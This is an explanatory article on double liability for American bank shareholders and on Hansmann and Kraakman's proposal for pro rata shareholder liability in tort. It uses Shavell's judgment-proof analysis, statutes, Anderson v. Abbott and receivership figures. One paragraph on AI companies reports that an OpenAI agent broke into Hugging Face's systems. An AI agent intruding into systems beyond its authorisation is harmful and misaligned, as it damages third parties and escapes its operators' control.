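# Double liability for bank shareholders and proposals for unlimited shareholder liability in tort

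## What limited liability leaves unpaid, and the rules that would make owners pay more

Double liability was a rule of American banking law that made shareholders of a failed bank owe its creditors up to the par value of their shares, in addition to losing their investment. Par value is the nominal amount printed on a share, which was once close to what the first buyer paid but is now usually a token amount. Most American banks operated under the rule until the 1930s. Legal scholars have since debated a broader rule that would cover all kinds of companies. In 1991, the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that shareholders pay their proportionate part of any tort damages their company cannot pay. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, such as a negligent injury or the poisoning of a river.

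Both rules depart from limited liability, under which shareholders can lose only what they put into a company. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, is typical in that stockholders are not personally liable for the corporation's debts unless its founding certificate or their own conduct makes them so. *Limited Liability* (Carney, 1998) surveyed the reasons for such a rule. Investors who take no part in running a company will put money into risky ventures, and spread it over many of them, because no single failure puts the rest of their wealth at risk. Creditors avoid the enormous legal bills of pursuing shareholders one by one. Whoever still has a claim when the company's assets run out bears the loss.

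### Creditors who chose the company and victims who did not

A lender can look at a company's net assets before lending, charge more interest if they are small, or refuse the loan unless the owners guarantee it personally. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for such debts because it lets owners and lenders divide the risk as suits them both. A person living downwind of a chemical plant can't negotiate terms with the company before being harmed, so the owners alone decide how much of their own property victims can reach, by choosing how much capital to leave in the company.

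Customers and employees are harder to classify, because they dealt with the company before it hurt them. Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether people in their position could have judged the risk beforehand and declined it. Bank depositors, whom double liability mainly protected, look much more like lenders. Salter, Veetil and White (2017), in *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*, point out that where no government guarantees deposits, a bank's shareholders might take on extra liability voluntarily, because depositors would then accept lower interest. Companies get no such reduction in borrowing costs for accepting more liability to strangers, and this difference affects how far the history of bank liability can guide tort law.

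Lenders give tort victims some indirect protection. Unsecured lenders share what is left of a bankrupt company with the people it injured, so a dangerous borrower puts their money at risk. The legal scholar Larry Ribstein, whose argument Carney reviews, thought that the interest lenders charge and the monitoring they do in response make companies bear most of the cost of their torts. Carney objects that this leaves out any expected harm beyond the company's unsecured assets, which is the harm at issue. Secured lenders have first claim on particular assets and are paid from them before the victims, so a company that borrows against its property has less left to pay victims.

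### The judgment-proof problem

A company that can cause more harm than it is worth is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He observed that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings liability of $100,000 exactly like one that brings liability of $30,000. Owners can lose no more than the company's assets, so a harm or penalty above that amount gives them no further incentive to prevent accidents.

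In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care that costs *x*, and more care lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for any accident it causes, whether or not it was at fault, but it can pay no more than its assets *y*. If *y* is less than *h* and the injurer cares only about average losses, it minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. Each unit of care then saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough.

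Owners may also enter a business that ought not to exist. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million. Owners also have little reason to insure. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that others would otherwise bear.

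Hansmann and Kraakman report that in the main real case, asbestos, the reorganisation of the manufacturer Johns-Manville put $1.7 billion, the bulk of the firm's value, into a trust for claimants. By 1991 the trust had spent its endowment on 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the remaining claims had an estimated value of $6 billion. Such bankruptcies were rare among listed companies, but counting them may understate how often victims go underpaid. If a company with $3 billion in net assets does $10 billion of damage, its victims may well accept $2.5 billion and leave it solvent, since a trial could bring them at most $3 billion.

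The same worry now applies to AI companies. After an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, asked who should pay when models go wrong. By October, Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reported growing support for using strict liability to make AI companies improve safety. Such liability is effective only up to the amount a company can pay, so Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, considers in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* whether the leading developers would be judgment-proof.

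### One firm under every rule

Extended liability is any rule that makes shareholders owe more than their investment. Salter and colleagues define the main versions using a share with a face value of $100. Under single liability, which is ordinary limited liability, the shareholder owes nothing more when the company fails. Double liability can cost the shareholder up to another $100, and triple liability up to another $200. Under unlimited liability, shareholders must cover all the unpaid debt.

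Suppose a firm is worth 100, has no debts or insurance, and has shares with a total par value of 100. It has a 1 percent chance of causing a harm of 1,000, and a precaution costing 5 would remove that risk. The expected harm to victims is 10, so the precaution is worth buying. Whether the owners will buy it depends on their own expected loss, which is 1 percent of what they would lose if the harm occurred.

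| Rule | Most the owners can lose | Owners' expected loss | Does the precaution pay them? | Victims collect, if the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single liability | 100 | 1 | No | 100 |
| Double liability | 200 | 2 | No | 200 |
| Triple liability | 300 | 3 | No | 300 |
| Unlimited liability, owners able to pay | 1,000 | 10 | Yes | 1,000 |

The precaution becomes worthwhile for the owners when their total stake reaches 500, because 1 percent of 500 equals its cost of 5. They would need 400 at risk beyond the firm itself, a sort of quintuple liability. In general, the stake must be at least the cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in risk. The size of the harm does not affect this minimum, provided that the harm is at least as large as the stake. A firm with a 0.1 percent chance of doing harm of 10,000 imposes the same average loss of 10 on other people, but its owners would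 need a stake of 5,000 before a precaution costing 5 was worthwhile for them. For a given average harm, a fixed multiple of par value therefore does less to encourage precautions when the disaster is rarer and larger.

Double liability would still make this firm's owners buy any precaution that removed the risk at a cost between 1 and 2, which they would refuse under single liability. The benefit depends on how many such precautions a firm has not yet taken, which cannot be calculated from these figures. If the firm's 100 of assets carried a secured loan of 60, the owners would have only 40 to lose under single liability, and an expected loss of 0.4. Double liability in its old form also adds almost nothing where par value is a token amount, or where a company has issued shares without par value, as Delaware permits.

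Under negligence, the main alternative to strict liability, an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. Shavell showed that this makes the judgment-proof problem less severe. Suppose that the precaution costing 5 only cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. It would still be worthwhile, since it would reduce victims' average losses by 6. Strictly liable owners would need a stake of about 833 before the precaution paid for itself, while owners under a negligence rule would again need 500. Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than money. If care costs money, owners have less left to lose in an accident, but in this example that only lowers the 833 to 830. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, later examined how far the comparison between the two rules depends on that assumption.

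Hansmann and Kraakman point out that unlimited liability merely pushes the limit on owners' losses back to the point where personal bankruptcy takes effect. If the owners of this firm had only 300 between them outside it, their stake would be 400 and their expected loss 4, so they would still not buy the precaution.

### Each for a share, or each for the whole

When a company has several shareholders, the law must also determine how much of the unpaid debt each one owes. Under pro rata liability, each shareholder owes a portion of the debt equal to their fraction of the shares. Under joint and several liability, creditors can collect the whole debt from any one of them. Britain used joint and several liability for its unlimited banks, and California used the pro rata rule.

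Hansmann and Kraakman use a hotel company to compare two rules for shareholder liability. A wealthy investor holds 5 percent of the company, and two hoteliers with little money hold the other 95 percent. A fire causes tort damages that exceed the company's assets and insurance by $200 million. Under the pro rata rule, the investor owes 5 percent of these excess damages, or $10 million. Under the joint and several rule, the investor may owe all $200 million. The example is partly based on a hotel fire in San Juan that led to claims of $1.8 billion.

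How damages are divided among shareholders affects whether they pay for safety. Suppose that a rich investor holds 20 percent of the firm in the table and a partner with no other property holds 80 percent. If the harm occurs, the pro rata rule splits the 900 in excess damages so that the investor owes 180 and the partner owes 720, which the partner cannot pay. Together the two owners have 280 at stake and expect to lose 2.8, so they skip the precaution even though their liability is nominally unlimited. Under joint and several liability, the investor could lose the full 900 plus the 20 already in the firm. The investor's expected loss is then 9.2, which is enough to justify paying for the whole precaution alone.

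Joint and several liability gives rich shareholders a reason to monitor the firm's safety and insurance, but also a reason not to invest. Each additional company in a rich investor's portfolio exposes the investor's entire fortune to another risk, and the value of a share depends on the wealth of the other shareholders. Pro rata liability largely avoids both problems, which is the main reason Hansmann and Kraakman chose it for companies with many shareholders. Its drawbacks are that creditors cannot recover the portions of shareholders who are unable to pay, and that they must pursue every shareholder separately. Under joint and several liability, creditors can collect from the richest shareholder, who must then recover the others' portions. If every shareholder can pay, the two rules divide the loss in the same way, apart from collection costs.

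### Deterring owners and paying victims

Extended liability may deter owners from running a risk, and it may also compensate victims afterwards. In the table, double liability doubles what the victims collect without changing the owners' decision. Similarly, a bank whose shareholders paid in full after it failed may have gambled as freely as any other while it was open.

Other remedies also differ in whether they deter injurers or compensate victims. Criminal penalties, one of the policies Shavell lists, may deter an injurer who cannot pay damages, but they give the victim nothing. A public compensation fund pays victims but does not deter injurers. Compulsory liability insurance pays victims, and it improves care as long as the insurer can observe precautions and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot, the injurer may take less care than with no insurance, because its own assets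 are no longer at risk. Shavell (2005) returned to that problem in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, along with the main objection to asset requirements, that they can exclude people who ought to be in the business. In an example from his earlier article, a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 may be well worth running even if its owner could never pay for a $2 million accident.

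Shareholder liability can deter only if the people who pay can influence what the company does. A parent company can direct its subsidiary, but thousands of small shareholders depend on the managers even to learn what the risks are. For that reason Robert Thompson, one of the scholars in Carney's survey, associated managers' liability with deterrence and shareholders' liability with spreading losses. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that share prices would act as a check, since shares in a company that ran large tort risks would be worth less. But prices can respond only to risks that someone foresees, and the legal scholar Alan Schwartz argued that many mass torts come from hazards nobody could have known about at the time. Even unlimited liability for those hazards cannot make anyone more careful, so the case for it has to rest on whether shareholders or victims are better able to bear the loss.

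## Statutes and court rulings: how American double liability worked, from the 1810s to 1937

American states made bank shareholders liable for more than their investment long before Congress did, but they kept changing the rule. Pennsylvania adopted double liability in 1808 and dropped it in 1810, as Bodenhorn recounts in *Double Liability at Early American Banks* (2015). Massachusetts adopted it in 1811. Legislatures at that time created each bank by a special act, so they could set different terms for each. Some early rules applied only after misconduct, while others covered every unpaid debt.

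| State | Year | What shareholders owed when a bank failed |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1827 | Up to par value, until the state substituted insurance for banknotes in 1829 |
| Maine | 1831 | Losses from the directors' mismanagement that the directors could not pay |
| Rhode Island | 1833 | All unpaid debts, whatever the cause of the failure |
| Indiana | 1834 | Up to par value after a fraudulent insolvency, once the president's and directors' own property had run out |
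| Florida (one bank) | 1843 | Up to three times the value of their stock |
| Georgia (19 banks) | 1856 | All unpaid debts, in proportion to their shares |

The Georgia charters applied to bank debts almost the same rule that Hansmann and Kraakman proposed for torts in 1991. Rules that imposed liability only for misconduct gave creditors much less protection. Bodenhorn notes that mismanagement was hard to prove and that a court might take years to rule on it.

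New York's second attempt at double liability had the most influence. A constitutional convention approved the rule in 1846, and it took effect in 1850. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts 2021) identifies it as the model for the later federal clause. Several other states adopted double liability within two years of New York, usually together with free banking, which let anyone who met standard conditions open a bank without a special act. Free banks had to deposit bonds as security for the banknotes they issued. The bonds protected noteholders but not depositors, and according to Bodenhorn, double liability gave depositors the protection they lacked. States where deposits had grown relative to notes were more likely to adopt it. Double liability was also cheap, and *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues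 2021) cites research showing that 32 of the 39 states that ever adopted it did so before they had a department to supervise banks.

Historians disagree about how many states had adopted double liability by the early 1850s. Bodenhorn puts it at about half, while Salter and colleagues give fewer than ten in 1851. Differences in dates and definitions could explain the whole gap. There were 31 states in 1851, so half would be 15 or 16. Indiana, New Jersey, Ohio and Virginia passed their laws during 1851 and Wisconsin in 1852, so a count made at the start of 1851 would leave out all five. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had narrowed their rules in 1850, making shareholders doubly liable only for banknotes. Leaving out those two as well brings the total down to eight or nine. A strict count would also exclude any state that still required proof of mismanagement.

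### The federal clause of 1863

Congress created national banks, which have federal charters, during the Civil War. Section 12 of the first act, of February 25, 1863, imposed double liability in wording nearly identical to an amendment that Senator John Sherman of Ohio had proposed on February 9. Tufts and Tufts write that the 1863 act had no double liability clause and that Congress added one the following year, although they also quote Sherman's proposal.

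Sherman, the clause's sponsor, argued for it mainly as a way to compensate creditors. He told the Senate that they should have "something more than the stock to fall back upon", and that a second sum equal to the stock would make them safe. He added that a great majority of the states already followed the principle, which is hard to reconcile with either historian's count unless he included the partial rules. He also expected the clause to deter risk. Bodenhorn quotes him as saying in the 1863 debates that double liability tends to keep shareholders and directors from "engaging in hazardous operations".

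Sherman deliberately left out any means of enforcement. He had a detailed section ready but preferred to state the liability and let a future Congress supply the remedy. The receiver under the 1863 act could collect debts owed to the bank and sell its property, but had no express power to pursue shareholders.

Congress supplied that power sixteen months later, when it replaced the whole statute. Section 50 of the *National Bank Act* of June 1864 allowed the receiver to enforce the shareholders' liability if necessary to pay the bank's debts. Section 12 now made shareholders responsible "equally and ratably, and not one for another", which meant pro rata liability. The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Knox* that the insolvency of some shareholders did not increase what the rest had to pay.

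The 1864 act exempted shareholders of an existing state bank that joined the national system from double liability if the bank had at least $5 million in paid-in capital and a surplus equal to 20 percent of that capital. The bank had to keep this surplus intact and could pay no dividends while the surplus was below 20 percent. Congress thus let the largest of these banks hold a smaller sum in advance instead of exposing their shareholders to a larger claim after a failure.

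### The rules around 1930

The federal law encouraged states to adopt similar rules. Salter and colleagues count 18 states that required double liability in 1875 and 34 in 1930. Colorado had triple liability, and California had unlimited pro rata liability, which it also applied to ordinary companies. Salter and colleagues list ten states with single liability in the early twentieth century, while Aldunate and colleagues find nine in 1928. Mississippi's adoption of double liability in 1914 may explain the difference.

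Alabama, Connecticut, Missouri, New Jersey, Tennessee and Virginia were among the states with single liability in 1928. New Jersey and Virginia had adopted double liability in 1851, so they must have abandoned it by then. National banks in these states were still subject to the federal rule of double liability. A Missouri banker could therefore choose double liability with a national charter or single liability with a state one, although the charter also affected how much the bank could lend on real estate and how much cash it had to hold.

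### How a receiver assessed the shareholders

Under the 1864 act, a national bank defaulted when it refused to exchange one of its own notes for lawful money. The holder had a notary record the refusal and report it to the comptroller of the currency, the official in charge of national banks. The comptroller sent an agent to investigate. If the agent confirmed the default, the comptroller declared the bank's deposited bonds forfeit, and the Treasury paid the noteholders. The comptroller could then appoint a receiver for the rest of the bank's affairs. A bank that denied the default had ten days from notice of the agent's appointment to ask a federal court to stop the proceedings.

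The receiver took over the books and assets, collected loans and sold property with a court's approval. The statute allowed claims on shareholders only if necessary to pay the debts, so the first task was to estimate the shortfall. The comptroller then levied the assessment, which could be for less than the full par value. Bodenhorn reports that when the Empire City Bank of New York closed in 1854 under the state's version of the rule, its receiver demanded only $12.12 on each $100 share.

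Selling a bank's assets could take years, so an early estimate might prove too low, but waiting for an exact figure would have kept depositors from their money. The courts therefore let the comptroller levy several assessments on the same shareholders during the liquidation, according to Tufts and Tufts, who draw on a 1992 article by the law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller. A person with $1,000 of stock might get a demand for $300 in the first year and another for $500 in the third, but the total could not exceed $1,000. The courts also allowed interest from the date of the assessment, which reduced shareholders' incentive to delay payment.

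The receiver sent the demand for payment to the people listed as shareholders in the bank's books. Some of them had sold their shares months earlier to buyers whose names the bank had not yet entered. The courts still held the listed owners liable, because depositors relied on the list when judging whether the shareholders could pay. A seller escaped liability only by showing that he had tried in good faith to have the sale recorded and that the bank had neglected to record it. The actual owner was liable too. In *Anderson, Receiver, v. Abbott, Administratrix, et al* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a receiver could sue both, with any payment by one reducing what the other owed.

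**Shareholders with deposits.** Some shareholders asked to subtract their own deposits from the assessment, but the courts refused. Suppose a shareholder owed $100 on their stock and had $100 deposited in the failed bank, which eventually paid depositors 60 cents on the dollar. With the subtraction, the shareholder would pay nothing and in effect recover the entire deposit, while other depositors lost 40 percent. Under the courts' rule, the shareholder had to pay the $100 and then wait with the other depositors for $60.

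**Sales before the failure.** An honest, properly recorded sale normally ended the seller's liability, even if the buyer later could not pay. Insiders who knew that their bank was in trouble could try to exploit this by "selling" shares to a penniless associate while remaining the real owners, but the courts disregarded such sales. Congress went further in the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. Anyone who transferred shares within sixty days before the failure, or at any time knowing that it was coming, had to pay whatever the new owner did not. Some states kept sellers liable for up to a year. A parent who gave shares to a minor child also remained liable, even if the gift was sincere and the bank was sound at the time, because a child could not take over the obligation.

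When a shareholder died, an estate that still held the shares remained liable. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that the liability was personal and ended with the shareholder's death. However, the receiver had to claim against the estate under state law as an unsecured creditor, with no priority over the dead person's other debts. Section 5152 of the federal banking statutes, collected in *Title 62 National Banks*, protected executors and trustees from having to pay out of their own pockets.

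Shareholders who still refused to pay had to be taken to court, often in several states. Lawyers for the Empire City Bank's shareholders delayed collection for nearly three years. Receivers of national banks eventually collected about half of what they demanded.

The money went to the Treasury. The comptroller advertised for claims in newspapers for three months and then distributed the money from time to time, paying each creditor the same percentage of its proven claim. Creditors with collateral came first, as did the costs of the receivership and any sum the government was still owed for redeeming the bank's notes. If any money remained after all debts were paid, which was unlikely, the shareholders received it in proportion to their stock.

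### BancoKentucky and the holding company

By the late 1920s many bank shares belonged to holding companies, which existed to own stock in other companies. If a holding company owned all of a bank's shares, the receiver could assess only that company, which might own nothing except shares in other banks. Its own investors had ordinary limited liability. Comptroller John Pole conceded to a Senate committee that these arrangements largely neutralized double liability and that his office had done nothing about it.

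Not every holding company was set up to avoid the liability. An executive of the First Bank Stock Corporation, one of the largest, told the same committee that the company had planned to incorporate in Minnesota, where its investors would have had double liability. It chose Delaware at the last minute because investors in three neighboring states complained that they would otherwise pay inheritance tax twice. Some holding companies kept enough cash or marketable securities to meet any assessment. A Wisconsin statute imposed the liability on holding companies' own shareholders.

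The Supreme Court addressed the problem in *Anderson v. Abbott*. In July 1929 the managers of the National Bank of Kentucky and an affiliated trust company formed the BancoKentucky Company, or Banco, in Delaware. Nearly all of the bank's shareholders exchanged their shares for Banco stock, and Banco raised $9.9 million in cash by selling more stock to them and to the public at $25 a share. The certificates described this stock as "full-paid and non-assessable". Banco spent much of its cash on shares in other banks and $2 million on a promissory note from its president, who later went bankrupt.

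The National Bank of Kentucky failed in November 1930, and Banco failed with it. In February 1931 the comptroller assessed the bank's shareholders $4 million, payable by April 1. The receiver first sued Banco itself, as owner of the shares, and won. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the judgment in *Laurent v. Anderson* (1934), but Banco could pay only about $90,000 of it. The receiver then sued Banco's own shareholders for the rest. Two lower courts found that Banco's founders had acted in good faith and ruled for the shareholders. In March 1944 the Supreme Court reversed those rulings by five votes to four.

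Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the majority, accepted the finding of good faith but held that motive did not matter. A shareholder who sold out completely was free of the liability. A shareholder who kept an investment in the bank, and control over it, through another company was still liable if that company lacked "resources commensurate with the risks". Banco lacked them because most of its assets were shares in banks that carried double liability of their own. The failure of one bank in the group was likely to damage the others, so Banco would be least able to pay just when depositors needed the money. Douglas distinguished Banco from a company that held bank stock as part of a diversified portfolio. The majority's reasoning depended on Banco's inability to pay, whereas Tufts and Tufts describe assessments as simply passing through a holding company to its shareholders.

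People who had bought Banco stock for cash, and had never owned shares in the bank, were also liable. Douglas compared two investors with $10,000 each. One buys bank shares and exchanges them for Banco stock, while the other buys Banco stock directly and Banco uses the money to buy bank shares. Both end up with the same investment, so Douglas saw no reason to hold only the first liable. Each Banco share therefore carried liability for the fraction of a bank share it represented. If that was a tenth of a bank share assessed at $100, the holder owed $10.

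Justice Robert Jackson, for the four dissenters, thought that no statute supported this rule. Congress had imposed double liability on the shareholders of national banks, not on the shareholders of companies that owned them. Either the exchange of shares was valid and the former bank shareholders owed nothing, or it was invalid and they owed the full amount. Jackson was willing to consider the second possibility, which would have left depositors exactly where they would have been without Banco. But the majority had reduced the old shareholders' liability and charged the difference to newcomers, who had relied on certificates saying they would owe no further payments. By then depositors had recovered 77 percent of their money, while about 6,000 Banco shareholders had lost their entire investment.

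Jackson also pointed out that Congress had chosen a different solution. Under the Banking Act of 1933, a holding company that wanted to vote its bank shares had to build up a reserve of marketable assets other than bank stock. After a five-year grace period, the reserve had to equal 12 percent of the par value of its bank shares, then rise by at least 2 percentage points a year to 25 percent. A full reserve would cover the whole assessment on a bank that made up a quarter of the group, but only a quarter of the assessments if all the banks failed together. The majority's rule offered creditors more in a general collapse because it reached the investors' own wealth, but it required separate lawsuits against thousands of people. Douglas insisted that ordinary companies had no reason to worry, because the decision protected a liability that Congress had already created.

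### Repeal, 1933 to 1937

Legislatures began abolishing the rule long before that judgment. The Banking Act of June 1933 removed double liability from new national bank shares, and a 1935 act let banks end it for existing shares from July 1, 1937, after giving notice. Most states also abolished the rule. In his dissent, Jackson counted at least 31 that had done so, some conditionally, and only five that had kept it intact. Arizona was the last to repeal it, in 1956.

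Assessments had made double liability hated. Aldunate and colleagues describe how, during the Depression, receivers sent demands to large numbers of people who had just lost their investment and were often already in financial trouble. Many had taken no part in running the bank and could reasonably ask why they should pay for the managers' mistakes. A political movement formed to end the practice.

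Federal deposit insurance, which Congress also created in 1933, seemed to give legislators a replacement for the assessments. New York had similarly replaced double liability with state insurance of banknotes in 1829. Insurance could repay depositors quickly and in full, whereas assessments took years to collect and the amount recovered depended on what the shareholders still owned. Depositors who knew they would be repaid also had less reason to rush to withdraw their money at the first rumor of trouble.

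In their 1992 article, Macey and Miller argued that this exchange was a mistake, and that the repeal was a political response to the hardship of the Depression, not a judgment that double liability had failed. Insured depositors no longer need to care how their bank invests, and its shareholders again have limited liability, so nobody with money at stake has much reason to restrain a bank that is close to failure. In *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systematically Important Financial Institutions* (2020), Romano, Enriques and Macey proposed a capped extra liability for shareholders of the financial companies whose collapse would do the most damage to others.

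Pole had argued against the rule to the Senate with a simple calculation. A bank with $100,000 of capital would ordinarily hold about $1 million in deposits, so the assessment would cover only 10 percent of deposits even if every shareholder paid in full. In practice, receivers collected about half of what shareholders owed. Jackson also thought the liability had done little in practice for depositors. These objections concern compensation, though, and a payment too small to rescue depositors could still be large enough to worry a banker who owned a tenth of the shares.

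Kane and Wilson (1997) challenge Macey and Miller more directly. In *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, they argued that the rule lost its effectiveness as bank ownership became dispersed, an argument that Aldunate and colleagues also report. The directors who owned most of a small bank also decided which loans to make, whereas most shareholders of a large bank had no say in lending. On this view, double liability had stopped suiting the largest banks before Congress repealed it, though it might still have suited the small local banks that made up most of the system.

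Congress could have combined deposit insurance with double liability by insuring depositors and letting the insurer collect assessments from shareholders. This would have kept shareholders at risk of assessment while sparing depositors the wait for repayment. Instead, federal law came to require the deposit insurer to waive any state-law claim against a failed bank's shareholders, so double liability had little effect even at the few banks that kept it voluntarily.

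## Receivers' accounts: how much shareholders paid

The comptroller's annual reports summarized what each receiver of a national bank took in and paid out. Tufts and Tufts used these summaries to study 2,699 banks that failed between 1865 and 1935 and whose receivers had finished their work. Their totals come from the comptroller's combined results for 2,973 receiverships, published in 1939. Receivers demanded $181 million from shareholders and collected $95 million, or 52 percent. Hendrickson (2014), in *Contingent Liability, Capital Requirements, and Financial Reform*, reports that Macey and Miller had earlier found a rate of over 50 percent for 1865 to 1934.

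Receivers levied an assessment at 2,537 of the 2,699 banks. They collected 52.0 percent of what they had demanded at the median bank, less than 17.8 percent at a tenth of the banks, and more than 85.3 percent at another tenth. The combined rate is almost the same as the median, so it does not seem to depend on a few very large failures.

### What the assessments added for creditors

Unsecured creditors, including depositors, proved claims of $942.9 million against the failed banks and received $593.3 million. The $95 million from shareholders equaled 16 percent of that payment. Under single liability, creditors would have received roughly $498 million. If shareholders had also paid the $86 million that was never collected from them, creditors could have received about $679 million.

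| Case | Paid to creditors | Share of proved claims | Loss on a $100 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assessments | $498.3 million | 53% | $47 |
| What happened | $593.3 million | 63% | $37 |
| Every assessment paid in full | $679.3 million | 72% | $28 |

The assessments were therefore worth about $10 on a claim of $100, and they reduced creditors' total losses by a little over a fifth. If shareholders had paid in full, creditors would have received another $9.

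These figures are calculated as if the same banks would have failed under any rule, with the same assets and debts. They also leave out the cost of collecting from shareholders. Most other receivership costs had to come out of the bank's assets anyway, so only the extra cost of demands and lawsuits matters. If that took a tenth of the money collected, the estimate of what creditors would have received without assessments would rise only from 53 to 54 percent. The 72 percent figure is an upper limit, because full collection at some banks would have brought in more than creditors were owed.

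Senator Sherman had expected creditors to be safe if shareholders were liable for a second sum equal to their stock. In total, that sum fell far short of creditors' losses. Without assessments, creditors would have lost about $445 million, almost two and a half times what receivers demanded from shareholders. At the actual rate of collection, receivers would have had to demand 4.7 times as much to cover the whole loss, and shareholders who could not pay the first demand would probably not have been able to pay a larger one.

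Double liability worked better at some banks than the totals suggest. Tufts and Tufts report that creditors lost money in 80 percent of the receiverships, while receivers levied assessments in 94 percent. In at least 14 percent of the receiverships, then, shareholders faced an assessment and creditors lost nothing.

### Why a bank's capital mattered

The value of an assessment to creditors depended on how much stock a bank had relative to its debts, which varied greatly among the failed banks. The first column of figures below gives the capital ratios that Tufts and Tufts found at the time of failure. The other two are calculated from those ratios, treating all capital as stock at par and everything else on the balance sheet as debt.

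| Failed banks, ranked by capital ratio | Capital as a share of assets | Most an assessment could add per $100 of debt | Added if shareholders paid 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 6.16% | $6.60 | $3.40 |
| 25th percentile | 8.77% | $9.60 | $5.00 |
| Median | 13.52% | $15.60 | $8.10 |
| 75th percentile | 23.96% | $31.50 | $16.40 |
| 90th percentile | 43.69% | $77.60 | $40.30 |

Creditors of a bank near the top of this range could hope for a substantial payment even if many shareholders defaulted. Near the bottom, they would have received less than $7 per $100 of debt even if every shareholder had paid the assessment in full. Comptroller Pole's objection that the assessment on an ordinary bank would cover only a tenth of its deposits fits the failed banks as a group. Their combined capital was 10.7 percent of their assets, or $12 per $100 of debt. More than half of the banks had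 higher ratios, so the larger failed banks probably had less capital relative to their assets than the small ones.

The figures in the calculated columns may be too high. The 2,699 banks reported capital of $356.6 million, but receivers of the slightly larger group demanded only $181 million. Receivers did not always ask for the full par value. Reported capital may also have included surplus, such as retained profits, for which shareholders owed nothing further.

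The assessment also had to cover a shortfall that varied in size from bank to bank. When a receivership began, examiners estimated how much of the bank's assets was worthless. Across all 2,699 banks, the worthless assets came to $480.0 million, a third more than the banks' total capital. They equaled 81.9 percent of capital at the median bank, 160.6 percent at the 75th percentile and 284.7 percent at the 90th.

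A bank's capital absorbs losses up to 100 percent of capital. An assessment for the same amount absorbs the next 100 percent if shareholders pay in full, but only 52 percent at the median rate of collection. If losses include only worthless assets, an assessment collected at the median rate would have left creditors short by about 9 percent of capital at the 75th percentile of losses. At the 90th percentile, even full payment would have left them short by 85 percent of capital.

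Worthless assets exceeded capital at 1,140 banks, or 42 percent, but creditors lost money at about twice that proportion. Examiners classed other assets as doubtful, and many of these must have sold for less than their stated value. Creditors with collateral were also paid before the others. Salaries, legal fees and the upkeep of unsold property, along with interest on federal loans, took roughly another 7 to 11 percent of the assets. After 1933, these loans let receivers pay depositors before selling everything.

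For these reasons, assessments made up a modest part of the money most receivers raised. At the median bank, they supplied 9.6 percent of the combined proceeds from assets and shareholders. The proportion was below 3.4 percent at a tenth of the banks and above 27.6 percent at another tenth. These percentages are mostly lower than the 16 percent given earlier because they compare assessments with all the money raised, including money that went to secured creditors and expenses.

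### Why receivers collected only half

Many of the people who owed assessments had run the bank. Federal law required every director of a national bank to own at least $1,000 of its stock, and managers often owned much more. Hendrickson points out that these people often faced insolvency themselves when their bank failed. A small-town banker's other property was likely to be a farm, a shop or loans to neighbors, all of which lost value in the same slump that ruined the bank, leaving the banker less able to pay the assessment.

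Collecting from shareholders became harder during the Depression. Macey and Miller found that many shareholders were insolvent by then, and bank ownership had become more dispersed. *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) explains that Congress had contributed to this dispersion in 1927 by allowing national banks to issue shares with a par value below $100. A receiver with hundreds of small claims had to spend more to collect each dollar, and a $25 claim on someone in another state was rarely worth a lawsuit. Because liability was pro rata, the receiver could not charge richer shareholders more to make up the shortfall.

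Collection rates also differed greatly by place. Receivers collected 85.4 percent in Delaware and 75.2 percent in Massachusetts, but only 25.1 percent in Nevada and 16.3 percent in the District of Columbia. They generally did worse west of the Mississippi, except in Utah and California. Tufts and Tufts do not test the reasons, but differences in shareholders' wealth and in the dates of the failures could both have contributed. Some of the state rates are based on small sums. In New Hampshire, receivers collected 74.7 percent, or $174,000 of the $233,000 they demanded, and that demand was little more than a thousandth of the national total.

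Receivers of state banks may have collected less. Anderson and colleagues report that in states with double liability, enforcement was stricter for national banks than for state banks. The 52 percent figure is therefore better evidence about the federal system than about American double liability as a whole.

The published figures give totals for each bank, so they do not show how much extra money each shareholder had at risk. Where shareholders together paid half of what they owed, each may have expected to pay half, and so had half as much extra money at risk as the law intended. But the total would be the same if half of the shares belonged to people who paid everything and half to people who paid nothing. The first group would have had the full legal incentive to be careful and the second none, so it would matter a good deal which group controlled the bank.

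### Banks that closed voluntarily

Owners could avoid a receiver by closing their bank while it could still pay its debts. Tufts and Tufts count 14,394 national charters granted in the system's first 72 years, but only 5,290 national banks still existed by 1937. Of the banks that had disappeared, 5,907 had liquidated voluntarily, which is 41 percent of all charters and about twice the number of receiverships.

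Macey and Miller, and later the economic historian Eugene White, took these closures as a sign that double liability worked. Managers who owned much of the stock knew the bank's condition before anyone else. If they expected it to become insolvent, they could avoid an assessment by selling the assets and repaying depositors in full.

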